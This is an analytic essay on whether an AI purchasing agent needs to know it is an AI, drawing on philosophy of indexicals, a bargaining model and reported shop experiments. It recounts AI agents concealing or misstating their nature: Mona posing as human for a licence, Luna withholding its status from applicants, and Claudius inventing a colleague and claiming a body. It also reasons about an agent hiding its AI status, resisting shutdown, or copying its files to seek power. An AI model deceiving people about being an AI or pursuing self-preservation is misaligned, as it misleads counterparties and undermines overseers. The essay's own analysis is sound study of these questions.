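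Scripted answers are cheaper and would cover many of the questions. The credential can record who authorised the agent and up to what amount, and the software company can write a standard statement about its other customers. Scripts are not enough when a question is also a move in the negotiation. The sales manager might say that if the same software works for his rival, he wants a confidentiality clause and another 2% on the price. A scripted reply about data protection does not answer that demand. To decide whether to pay the extra €720 on a €36,000 order, the planner has to judge how real the risk to the supplier is and what else would reassure him.

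The firm could also hand all such questions to a human colleague. This is the safest fix and sometimes the right one, such as when the supplier asks for a person. But the colleague has to read a week of correspondence before answering, while the supplier waits. Carlsmith says that human involvement can be a useful check on a modular system, but he expects pressure to remove it as humans slow the system down more and more. He adds that a human who doesn't meaningfully constrain the system may make no difference to how it behaves. A buyer who approves forty drafts in an hour would be an example.

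Telling the planner takes much less work than any of these. One line in its instructions could state that the agent negotiating for the chair maker is an AI and that other companies use the same software. That might not be enough by itself. Diep found that adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon role raised acknowledgments from 22.7% to 66.6%, still far below the rate under neutral instructions. A firm that informs its planner therefore still has reason to keep the label and the filter.

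How well a planner can work without knowing that the firm's agent is an AI therefore depends on the task. A system that reorders screws from a catalogue will rarely face a question about who authorised it, so a label and a few scripts would serve it well. An executive AI negotiates unusual deals with people who have reason to ask. In those deals, a planner that lacks this fact will misread some questions, and fixing the problem means either giving it the fact or moving part of its job to another component. The fact need not take the form "I am an AI", though, and the planner might do as well with information about the firm's agent.

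### Whether the whole system knows

Someone could accept that the planner doesn't know it is an AI and still say that the purchasing system as a whole does. Carlsmith takes a similar view of planning. None of the programs in his divided chief executive is a strategically aware planner, but he holds that the system they form is one. This is deliberate, since its designers built the system to plan.

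He also counts a system as planning with a model of the world if it does so, or does something close enough that the difference would not help anyone predict its behaviour. By that standard, the chair maker's connected programs could count as representing their AI status even if no component contains a sentence saying so. An outsider who assumed that the system knows it is an AI would correctly predict that it discloses to the right people, avoids claiming to be human, allows for the label penalty and sends a colleague to lunch.

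However, a system doesn't know that it is an AI just because one of its components stores that fact. In the design with a monitor, if the planner accepts the lunch invitation and the monitor then deletes the sentence, the system has the fact but did not use it to choose the plan. This is more like a company whose legal department has read a contract that its purchasing department has not. The system with the good forecaster more plausibly knows that it is an AI, because the effect of its AI status influences which plan it chooses.

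A new situation would distinguish the two cases. Suppose a supplier offers a discount to any buyer who records a video testimonial about the mill. If the programs together notice that the purchasing system should not pose as a satisfied human customer, and propose a colleague or a written statement instead, it is hard to deny that the system as a whole takes its AI status into account. If the engineers have to write a new rule for each new case, they hold most of the knowledge.

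The modular design can show only that a planning component may not need to know that it is an AI, at least in routine purchasing. But the better the connected programs handle unforeseen cases, the more reason there is to say that the executive AI as a whole knows what it is.

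## Whether a plan needs "I am an AI" or only facts about the firm's agent

The planner can be told that the chair maker's negotiator is an AI without being told that the planner is that negotiator. The arguments about whether this impersonal fact is enough come from a philosophical dispute about whether people need "I" thoughts to act. Applying those arguments to executive AI is a reconstruction.

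Suppose the chair maker's software calls the purchasing agent "Agent 7". The planner has a file of facts about Agent 7: it is an AI, it buys steel, and it may agree contracts worth up to €50,000. The planner writes its plans in the third person, such as "Agent 7 offers €900 a tonne". Engineers have connected the planner's output to the mail server, which sends the email for every plan that begins with "Agent 7". The planner never produces the thought "I am Agent 7".

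### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually Perry realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe what he would express as "I am making a mess".

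An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry argues that no name or description can replace the "I" in this explanation. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. Even seeing himself would not have been enough. He could have mistaken his reflection in a mirror for another customer, pointed and said, truly, "He is making a mess", and walked faster to catch him.

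A purchasing system could make the same mistake. Suppose a fault makes the mail server send each of Agent 7's emails five times, and the sales manager complains that somebody at the chair maker is flooding his inbox. A planner that does not realise that the complaint is about Agent 7 might apologise and promise to find the culprit, in an email that the server would also send five times.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They have no more facts about the world to learn, so Lewis concludes that they lack a different sort of knowledge, which consists in ascribing a property to oneself.

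His example is about knowledge, and applying it to action takes a further step. If both gods learned that the thrower of thunderbolts ought to stop, neither would know whether this applied to him. But the example is also a problem for the view that all action requires self-knowledge, since one of the gods has been throwing manna without knowing that he does.

Perry's story is often used to illustrate a stronger claim than he made. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) writes that many readers took him to mean that the belief that moves someone to act must include an inner "I" or "now", and that he never claimed this. When he sees a full mug of beer on the table in front of him, he learns that he has a beer within reach, and he can pick it up without any inner word for himself.

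### The case against "I"

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that action requires first-person thoughts. Their main example is François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he thinks "I am about to be shot". They explain it without "I", by saying that François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks.

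An onlooker called Anais might believe and want exactly the same things as François, yet she would not duck. Cappelen and Dever explain the difference with an "action inventory", the range of actions an agent can perform. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in hers, so the same intention produces an action in him and nothing in her. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their earlier book, *The Inessential Indexical*, the agent doesn't even have to be aware that the intention matches an action in the inventory.

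Agent 7 resembles their example of Robbie, a robot whose map of the world shows Robbie as one more object, tagged "R". To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R, reduces the distance between R and the book, and moves R's arm. This gets the book onto the table even though nothing on the map marks R as special. They also describe a distracted chief executive who only has to want a beer to get one, because his assistants monitor his brain and track where he and the beer are.

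Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to assume that an agent must represent everything its success depends on. A baseball player catches a fly ball by running so that a certain rate of change stays constant, but he doesn't need any beliefs about rates of change.

They suspect that people often act like Robbie, but they do not claim that people generally do. Their opponents hold that every possible action needs a first-person thought, so a single possible counterexample is enough. Robbie shows only that a machine can move a book without thinking "I". A firm needs more, because its purchasing system has to do its whole job as well as a rival system that does think "I".

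### Replies, and what they mean for Agent 7

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* sets out the main replies. José Luis Bermúdez argues that an explanation of an action is incomplete if somebody could have all the beliefs and desires it mentions and still not act. For example, François could believe that François is about to be shot but stay in his chair because he thinks he is somebody else.

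Cappelen and Dever answer that this standard would make every explanation incomplete. Alex picks up a glass because she is thirsty and believes there is water in it. She would leave it alone if she believed that lifting it would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but nobody thinks an explanation of why she picked it up must mention torture. Explanations assume normal conditions, which don't include being mistaken about who one is.

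It may be normal for software, because a firm can copy its purchasing system, rename it and move it to another account in an afternoon. When the chair maker buys the castor maker, the castor maker's computers may list Agent 7 as "Buyer 2". If the planner then receives a notice that Buyer 2 may no longer sign contracts, it will go on signing them until it learns that Buyer 2 is Agent 7. So Bermúdez's objection has more force against Agent 7 than against François. But the planner lacks only the fact that both names belong to one agent, and an engineer can supply that fact without using "I".

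Dilip Ninan objects that François and Anais can both duck, so the inventory does not explain why only he does. This may be a sound objection to a theory of human psychology, but it does not show a fault in the software. Suppose the firm runs two copies of the planner with identical files, one wired to Agent 7 and the other to Agent 8, which books lorries. Like Lewis's gods, the copies have the same information about the world. Both conclude that Agent 7 should offer €900 and that Agent 8 should book a lorry for Friday. Because each copy is wired to only one agent, it carries out only that agent's half of the plan, and the steel gets bought and delivered.

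Stephan Torre's objection is more relevant to planning. If Anais had a magical power to make François duck but did not know about it, she would be unlikely to use it. According to Torre, she also needs the first-person belief that this action is one she can perform. Cappelen and Dever reply that people sometimes do things they believe they cannot do, such as finishing an ultramarathon after losing all hope of doing so, and that habit can explain which abilities people use.

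A planner that has to work out new plans could not rely on habit alone. It has to know that "Agent 7 raises the offer" will happen if it puts that step in the plan, while "the finance director approves the contract" will happen only if Agent 7 asks her and she agrees. A line in the file can supply this information by stating that the mail server carries out plans for Agent 7 and that everyone else has to be asked.

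With that line, though, "Agent 7" starts to look like another word for "I". Ruth Millikan, an earlier critic of the idea that indexicals are essential, described active self-names, which are mental names for a person whose behaviour the thinker knows how to direct from the inside. On her view, people may express such a name by saying "I", even though the name is not an indexical. "Agent 7" fits this description well.

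A defender of first-person knowledge could therefore say that the wiring gives the planner an equivalent of "I", even though the planner uses a different term. Cappelen and Dever would object that this makes the claim true by definition, because it counts anything that leads to action as first-personal. Both sides could approve the same design for the purchasing system, which means that their disagreement about Agent 7 is largely about terminology.

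The planner still has to recognise Agent 7 under other descriptions, as in the case of the flooded inbox. Lewis discusses an amnesiac lost in a library who cannot work out who he is from the books alone, but can if he combines them with what he sees around him. Similarly, the planner can compare the text quoted in the sales manager's complaint with Agent 7's outbox. Once it concludes that Agent 7 sent the duplicates, it can plan for Agent 7 to stop apologising and report the fault.

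The email itself does need an indexical. Perry says his point was about what indexicals convey to other people. When Jane hurries out of her office saying the meeting starts *now*, her colleague understands why she is leaving, which he would not if she had said it starts at noon. Similarly, a sales manager who reads "Agent 7 is an AI" learns little if he does not know that Agent 7 is writing to him. He learns what he needs to know if he reads "I am an AI" or "An AI wrote this message." The mail server can replace "Agent 7" with "I" in outgoing messages and "you" with "Agent 7" in incoming ones.

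These substitutions and lists of names take work to maintain. Perry notes that indexicals are efficient because the same words, or the same type of action, can serve many individuals in different places. A software company with a thousand customers can write "You are an AI agent acting for this company" once for all of them, and the line stays true when a customer renames its agent. This gives the software company a reason to build planners that use the first person even if the job doesn't require it.

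### What it costs not to know the label

In either form, the fact's value to the planner depends on how much it improves the planner's bargaining. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how this could work.

A proposer and a responder have 100 points to split. The proposer makes one offer of *x* points and keeps 100 − *x* if the responder accepts. The responder has a secret minimum and rejects any offer below it, in which case both get nothing. The minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50 if the responder thinks the proposer is human, and anywhere from 20 to 70 if the responder thinks the proposer is an AI.

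For a proposer who passes for human, the chance that the responder accepts an offer of up to 50 is *x*/50, so the expected earnings are

(100 − *x*) × *x*/50.

This rises until *x* reaches 50, where every responder accepts. A higher offer would only give points away, so the proposer does best by offering 50 and earning 50.

For a proposer who appears to be an AI, the chance of acceptance is (*x* − 20)/50 for offers between 20 and 70. The expected earnings are

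(100 − *x*)(*x* − 20)/50 = (−*x*² + 120*x* − 2000)/50.

The slope of this curve is (120 − 2*x*)/50, which is zero at *x* = 60. Four in five responders accept an offer of 60, so the proposer expects 40 × 0.8 = 32 points. A proposer who wrongly assumes the human range offers 50 instead. Three in five responders accept, so the proposer expects 50 × 0.6 = 30 points.

The label therefore lowers the proposer's earnings by 50 − 32 = 18 points, and not knowing about it lowers them by only another 2. The further loss is small because earnings change little near the best offer. The unaware proposer loses more deals but keeps more points from each deal that succeeds.

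The result depends on the ranges. If the AI label raises both ends of the human range by *s* points, where *s* is at most 50, the best offer is 50 + *s*/2. The label then reduces earnings by *s* − *s*²/200, and ignorance reduces them by a further *s*²/200. Doubling the shift quadruples the loss from ignorance, but that loss is still smaller than the loss from the label. Ignorance causes the larger loss when responders' minimums lie close together, as in the last two rows of the table. In every row, a proposer who passes for human offers 50 and earns 50, so an unaware AI also offers 50.

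| Minimum if proposer seems human | Minimum if proposer seems AI | Best offer for the AI | Earnings if aware | Earnings if unaware | Cost of the label | Cost of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 10–60 | 55 | 40.5 | 40 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0–50 | 20–70 | 60 | 32 | 30 | 18 | 2 |
| 0–50 | 40–90 | 70 | 18 | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| 0–50 | 50–100 | 75 | 12.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 40–50 | 45–55 | 55 | 45 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
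| 40–50 | 50–60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

In the last row, nobody accepts an offer of 50 from an AI, but everybody accepts 60. Knowing about the label is then worth 40 points. Steel suppliers who know each other's prices may have similar minimums, which would bring their market closer to the bottom of the table. But a buyer negotiating by email can usually raise a rejected offer, so not knowing about the label does less harm than in this game. The shift may also be tiny, as it was in Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game.

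The algebra is the same whoever does the calculation. The planner needs to know which range the responder's minimum comes from, and it can infer that from "the sales manager believes that Agent 7 is an AI" just as well as from any thought about itself.

If the sales manager has overlooked the label, the human range applies, and a planner that offers 60 because it is an AI earns 40 points instead of 50. That loss is five times as large as the loss from the opposite mistake. If *q* is the chance that he has noticed the label, an offer slightly above 50 does better on average than 50 only if 1.4*q* is greater than 1. The planner should therefore offer 50 unless it is more than about 71% sure that he has noticed.

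### Learning the right offer from past deals

A planner could also arrive at 60 without any information about labels, by trying different offers, recording the results and keeping the one that earns the most.

Pure trial and error would be slow, because the average payoffs from offering 50 and 60 differ by only 2 points, while a single deal yields either nothing or 40 to 50 points. The planner would need about 860 deals at each price before the difference was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously.

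A planner with a rough model of its suppliers would learn much faster. Suppose it knows that their minimums are spread evenly over a range of 50 points, but not where the range begins. If it offers 50 in each of fifty deals, suppliers will reject about twenty. From the rejections it can usually work out the start of the range to within 7 points. Its next offer will then be within 3.5 points of the best one, so it will lose at most a quarter of a point per deal.

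Such a planner is like the baseball player. Its behaviour fits the different way suppliers treat AI buyers, but it contains only a record of which offers they accepted. The forecasting program in the modular design works the same way, with richer records.

The records do have to separate Agent 7's deals from those of the human staff. If half the deals came from each and the planner pooled them, it would find that suppliers accept 80% of offers at 50 and 90% at 60. Since 50 × 0.8 = 40 is more than 40 × 0.9 = 36, it would keep offering 50 however many deals it studied. Adding a column for the negotiator's name solves this. The entry can be just "Agent 7", and the planner can learn that Agent 7 has to offer more without learning why.

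### Where past deals are no guide

In a new situation, knowing that Agent 7 is an AI lets the planner use other firms' experience. The firm will buy the castor maker only once, so the planner has no earlier purchases of it to learn from. It would have to rely on general knowledge of how owners respond to an AI that wants to buy their company, and it can apply that knowledge only if its file lists Agent 7 as an AI.

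New counterparties cause a milder version of the same problem. An average learned in one country may not hold in another, and a mill's new sales manager may not have noticed the label his predecessor knew about. A planner that has only learned to offer 60 cannot tell which of these differences matter, but one that knows the reason for the higher offer can consider whether it still applies.

Learning from offers is least useful when the planner must also decide whether to send a labelled negotiator. Suppose the chair maker could send a human buyer, Rosa, instead of Agent 7, and her time costs the equivalent of 10 points. She would earn 50 points, or 40 after her costs. An aware planner knows that Agent 7 would earn only 32, so it sends Rosa. An unaware planner expects Agent 7 to earn 50, so it sends Agent 7 and gets 30. The unaware planner therefore earns 10 points less than the aware one,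 whereas the gap was 2 points without the option of sending Rosa.

A planner that had learned the right offer from Agent 7's deals would get 32 and miss the better choice. If its records included Rosa's deals, it could learn that she gets better terms, but it might attribute them to her skill. When she went on holiday, it might replace her with Agent 8 instead of a human trainee, because Agent 8's deliveries have always arrived on time. To choose correctly, it has to know that Rosa and the trainee are human and the two agents are not.

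The planner faces similar choices about disclosure. In the EU the firm must disclose no later than the first interaction, but the planner can still decide whether Agent 7 starts by stating plainly what it is and who authorised it, or Rosa makes the first call and introduces it. The planner can also have Agent 7 check that a new sales manager has seen the label before it makes an offer. For each option, the planner has to predict what the sales manager will believe about Agent 7 and how he will respond.

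None of these choices requires the thought "I am Agent 7". The planner can compare Rosa with Agent 7 as it would compare two steel mills, and if it picks Rosa, the wiring turns the plan into an email from Agent 7 asking her to take over. But the planner must represent that Agent 7 is an AI, because it cannot learn from a record of past offers what would change if a human went instead.

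## What AI systems did when they ran shops or played human roles

Agent 7 is imaginary, but since 2025 real AI agents have run a few small businesses and dealt with customers, suppliers, job applicants and officials. These experiments are a weak test of whether such work requires a system to know that it is an AI. None of them compared an agent that knew this with an otherwise identical agent that did not, so they cannot show how much the knowledge helped. Most of the details also come from the companies that ran the experiments, which had an interest in publicity. But the experiments do show some ways an agent can use the knowledge that it is an AI, and what can happen when it loses track of that fact.

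### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

In the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler.

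Claudius's instructions described it as the owner of a vending machine and gave it a "home office". They also stated, in the second person, that it was a "digital agent" and that humans at Andon Labs could do physical work for it.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed, and when an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. According to VentureBeat, it told one employee it was already waiting at the vending machine.

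Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or deliver anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Claudius then noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never happened, where the security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. Claudius gave the employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

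Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It mentions that parts of the setup were misleading (for example, Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack) but does not claim that this was the cause. Claudius invented the colleague before it claimed to be human, so the mistake about its own nature may have been one symptom of a more general failure.

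The episode clearly made Claudius worse at its job while it lasted. An agent that thinks it has a body will plan to deliver a drink by hand, and the customer will never receive it. In Cappelen and Dever's terms, Claudius planned an action that was not in its inventory, which is the kind of error the argument from disclosure predicts. But the error does not settle whether the agent needs an "I" thought, because Claudius disregarded instructions that stated both what it was and which tasks required a human.

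Most of the shop's losses came from other mistakes, which an agent could make without ever doubting that it was an AI. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, asked customers to send money to an account it had made up, and gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.

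### What made the shop profitable

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius did better in the project's second phase. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius a customer database, a record of what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having weeks with a loss.

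Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before it quoted them. A second AI agent, the "CEO" Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

The account of this phase reports no second identity crisis. But because the models, tools and instructions all changed, there is no way to tell whether a steadier understanding that it was an AI contributed to Claudius's profits.

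Claudius still made mistakes about what it was allowed to do. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. Claudius and its CEO were also ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until someone told them about a 1958 law that bans such contracts. Knowing that it was an AI would not have prevented either mistake, but a list of what it was authorized to do could have prevented the first, and a legal check the second.

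The shop's customers knew they were dealing with an AI, and many of them saw this as a chance to make it misbehave. Anthropic's employees started trying as soon as they could chat with Claudius. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested a similar machine and talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that considered how people treat AI shopkeepers would have expected some of this and asked for proof more often.

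But a system that knew people saw it as an easy target and predicted their tricks might still have given in. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) likewise found that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff.

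### Luna's job interviews

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. Luna, which was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, commissioned a mural, negotiated with suppliers and hired the staff, which makes it one of the closest real examples of an executive AI.

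Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews, Good Morning America reported. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that some applicants received an offer after one call of five to fifteen minutes, and that Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked directly. Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund confirmed in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that Luna sometimes chose not to disclose this.

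At least one applicant seems to have taken Luna for a woman. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an applicant who called Luna "ma'am" and remarked that its camera was off. Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, told NBC News that he had been wary of AI scams on Indeed and left the interview impressed but "a little jarred".

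The accounts differ on how often Luna kept quiet about being an AI, and neither gives a count. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Luna never began by saying that it was an AI and admitted it only when pressed, while Backlund's version implies that it sometimes told candidates without being pressed.

Luna told Andon Labs that it would not lead with its AI status in a job listing because that "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Its prediction about deterring applicants is plausible. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that about a quarter fewer took part when they were told that an AI would match them with employers than when they were told that humans would do it or were told nothing about who did the matching.

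An AI boss might deter more people than an AI that only chooses which candidates to put forward, though in San Francisco it might attract some. If a quarter of Luna's 20 candidates had dropped out, 15 would have been left for two or three jobs. Luna may therefore have gained little by not disclosing that it was an AI, unless the best candidates would have left.

Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna also did not disclose that it was an AI to the suppliers it approached for art prints and for catering at the opening. Yet the press release announced that an AI ran the shop, and Andon Market advertises itself online as the city's "first AI-owned boutique". According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna managed the shop's marketing as well as its hiring. If so, Luna publicised that it was an AI where this would attract attention and withheld the fact where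 it might put people off.

This looks like first-person knowledge, since Luna seems to have applied a fact about itself differently to different audiences. But its silence might have a simpler explanation: human employers don't mention in job advertisements that they are human, so a model that has learned from such advertisements might leave out its own nature by default. Luna could then have come up with the reason about deterring applicants only when someone asked, since a model's explanation of its behaviour doesn't always match what caused it.

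That explanation fits another of Andon Labs' agents less well. Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm, posed as a human employee of the company when it applied for an alcohol licence. According to Observer, it did so because it believed that officials would give a human priority over an AI. Mona did not simply omit a fact, and its reason depended on how officials treat AI systems. (The EU's disclosure duty did not yet apply.)

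Mona's judgment about its own kitchen was much worse. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week of stocking the café, although there was no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode.

In the invented bargaining game, an AI gained only 2 points by adjusting its offer to the label, but would have gained another 18 by passing for human. An agent that understands that the label puts it at a disadvantage may therefore prefer to hide that it is an AI, so a firm that gives its planner this knowledge has a reason to keep the label out of the planner's control.

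### Who signed the lease, and who fired the employee

Andon Market's website calls Luna the shop's owner, but humans performed most of the important legal acts. The founders signed the lease. Andon Labs obtained the permits, legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the wages, according to bzh.life. Luna told Sherwood News that a human colleague approves some spending and that it refers major decisions, such as new opening hours, to a board.

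Luna was not always so careful when describing its own powers. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, it wrote that it could "technically" fire employees. But Andon Labs employed them, so Luna could at most decide that they should be fired and leave the company to do it. A system can evidently know that it is an AI and still be vague about what follows from that.

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook with rules on lateness and then forgotten about it. According to a Japanese summary by TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

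Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after a human pointed out that the employee had already received warnings. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, the other founder, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

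Luna failed here because it forgot its handbook and did not act on the lateness it had noticed. Its AI status mattered mainly for deciding who could carry out the dismissal, and a table of authority would have been enough for that. TechFeed also reports that Andon Labs gave the same case to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and one never did. The choice of model can therefore change a manager's decisions even when its AI status does not change.

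Andon Labs stressed that this was a single event in which it had to remind Luna to act, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) says the shop has no clear purpose except to market the startup behind it. The shop's publicity is another reason for caution, because journalists are more likely to hear about an applicant who was fooled than about a supplier who read that Luna was an AI and sent the candles anyway. Some customers presumably come because an AI runs the shop, so they are a poor guide to how people would treat the chair maker's purchasing system.

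The shop's income also does not show whether hiding Luna's AI status helped. In the spring, Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. The founders had not expected a profit, and rent alone was $7,500 a month, so even an excellent manager might have lost money.

### When a role gets in the way

Controlled tests of models in human roles avoid some of these problems because the researcher can change the role while keeping the model the same. In Diep's experiment, models that otherwise readily acknowledged being AIs mostly stopped doing so when they played human professionals.

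Luna also had a job that humans usually do, but it readily said it was an AI when the applicant mentioned the camera, though he had not asked. On that occasion it was more forthcoming than most of the answers in Diep's test. The instructions may explain the difference, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that Andon Labs told Luna to play a human manager.

These cases need different fixes. If a model knows it is an AI but its role keeps it from using that knowledge, the firm can change the role or add an instruction to answer honestly. In Diep's test, such an instruction increased disclosure but did not make it reliable. The instruction is likely to work less well if the model has worked out that silence brings in better applicants. It may have no effect on an agent that, like Claudius, mistakes itself for a human, because that agent can honestly answer that it is human. Someone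 else has to notice the mistake, as Anthropic's employees did.

Developers also try to train honesty about AI status into their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants the model to behave, states that Claude should never deny being an AI when someone asks directly and sincerely. Luna reportedly stayed silent about being an AI on the phone and admitted it when pressed, which is consistent with that rule. But a rule against denial doesn't by itself require a model to raise the subject. To comply with Article 50(1), a European firm whose agent behaved like Luna would still need a label or an explicit instruction to disclose.

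## Whether knowing it is an AI brings the awareness that power-seeking needs

A system that knows it is an AI may still fall far short of strategic awareness, the ability to plan using a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining and keeping power. The chair maker's purchasing system could tell every supplier that it is an AI and never have a reason to consider what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. How much the argument from disclosure adds to the case for worry depends on what else the system would have to know.

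### From "I am an AI" to "more power would help"

The table reconstructs one possible chain of thoughts from a purchasing system's knowledge that it is an AI to the awareness that power-seeking needs, and shows where the system might get each thought.

| Thought | Do disclosure duties require it? | Do counterparties' questions make it likely? | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am an AI | Someone has to disclose it, though not necessarily the planner | Yes: "Am I talking to a person?" | Training text; the developer |
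| I act for the chair maker | Yes, for the agent as a whole, under the Commission's guidelines | Yes: "Who are you buying for?" | The system's instructions |
| The chair maker limits my authority and can withdraw it | Partly, at approvals and reports | Yes: "Who authorised you?" | The firm's table of authority |
| Developers trained me and may be testing me | No | Seldom: "Do you learn from our emails?" | Training text; clues in the tests |
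| People can shut me down or replace me | No | Sometimes: "What if you change your software?" | General knowledge of computers |
| With more power, I could prevent that | No | No | General knowledge of business and people |

An agent must name its principal and reaffirm this at key steps such as authorisation and reporting, according to *EU AI Act update*, a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. A system that asks the finance director to approve a €60,000 contract needs some record that it is not allowed to approve the contract itself. It does not need to know that she could lower its limit tomorrow, because a rule that sends her every contract above €50,000 works whether or not the system knows this.

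Counterparties may bring the system closer to this awareness than the law does. Before he signs a three-year contract, the sales manager might ask what happens if the chair maker replaces its purchasing software. A good answer is that the contract binds the chair maker whichever system it uses. To give that answer, the planner has to represent its replacement as a possibility that bears on the contract, but it does not have to treat replacement as a problem for its own plans.

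Few of these thoughts are specific to AI. A human purchasing manager also acts for the firm within limits and can lose her job, and a system that mistook itself for her would believe the same about itself. A system that knows it is an AI can also consider different threats, such as retraining and deletion, and different ways to avoid them, such as copying itself to another computer.

An executive AI gets the idea that more power would help mainly from executive work itself. Carlsmith argues that people who want AI systems to pursue business objectives have an incentive to build ones that can recognise and use the available levers of power. To plan the purchase of the castor maker, the chair maker's system needs to understand what control over a company makes possible. It would need to understand this even if no law required disclosure and no supplier cared whether it was an AI.

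"I am an AI" is therefore a small fact, but it can make a lot of other information relevant to the system's plans. If the training text described how developers retrain and shut down AI systems, a planner that recognises itself as an AI can apply this to its own position. The amnesiac Brad Pitt can likewise act on the newspaper story once he realises it is about him.

A planner that never uses the word "I" could still seek power. If it can write "Agent 7 offers €900 a tonne", it can also write "Agent 7 copies its files to another server", and the software will make the copy if the system permits it. If impersonal knowledge is enough for buying steel, it is probably enough for seeking power too.

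### Why the job's requirements may hardly matter

Carlsmith also gives a reason to think the argument from disclosure makes little practical difference. In 2021 he wrote that training AI systems on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit what they understand about their strategic situation. People write online about data centres, AI companies and how to switch off a misbehaving system, so a model may have learned every thought in the table before it sends its first email.

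Developers also train assistants to say that they are AI systems, so a firm that uses such a model gets one that knows it is an AI, whether or not the job requires that knowledge. Carlsmith compares this kind of situation to a market for tables in which flammable wood is the only or cheapest material. Carpenters then have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for tables that do not burn.

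On this view, whether an executive AI's job requires it to know that it is an AI matters mostly for systems that nobody currently has much reason to build. The question would matter more if developers could easily remove that knowledge, because firms would then have to decide whether they could do without it.

### What tests of situational awareness have found

Researchers have tried to measure how much models know about their own circumstances. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) covered seven components. In one task, models read short texts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. *AwarenessBench* (2026) covers 15 abilities and includes a similar task. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that scores on the 2024 dataset correlate moderately with scores on a standard exam of general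 ability. The dataset may therefore partly measure general capability.

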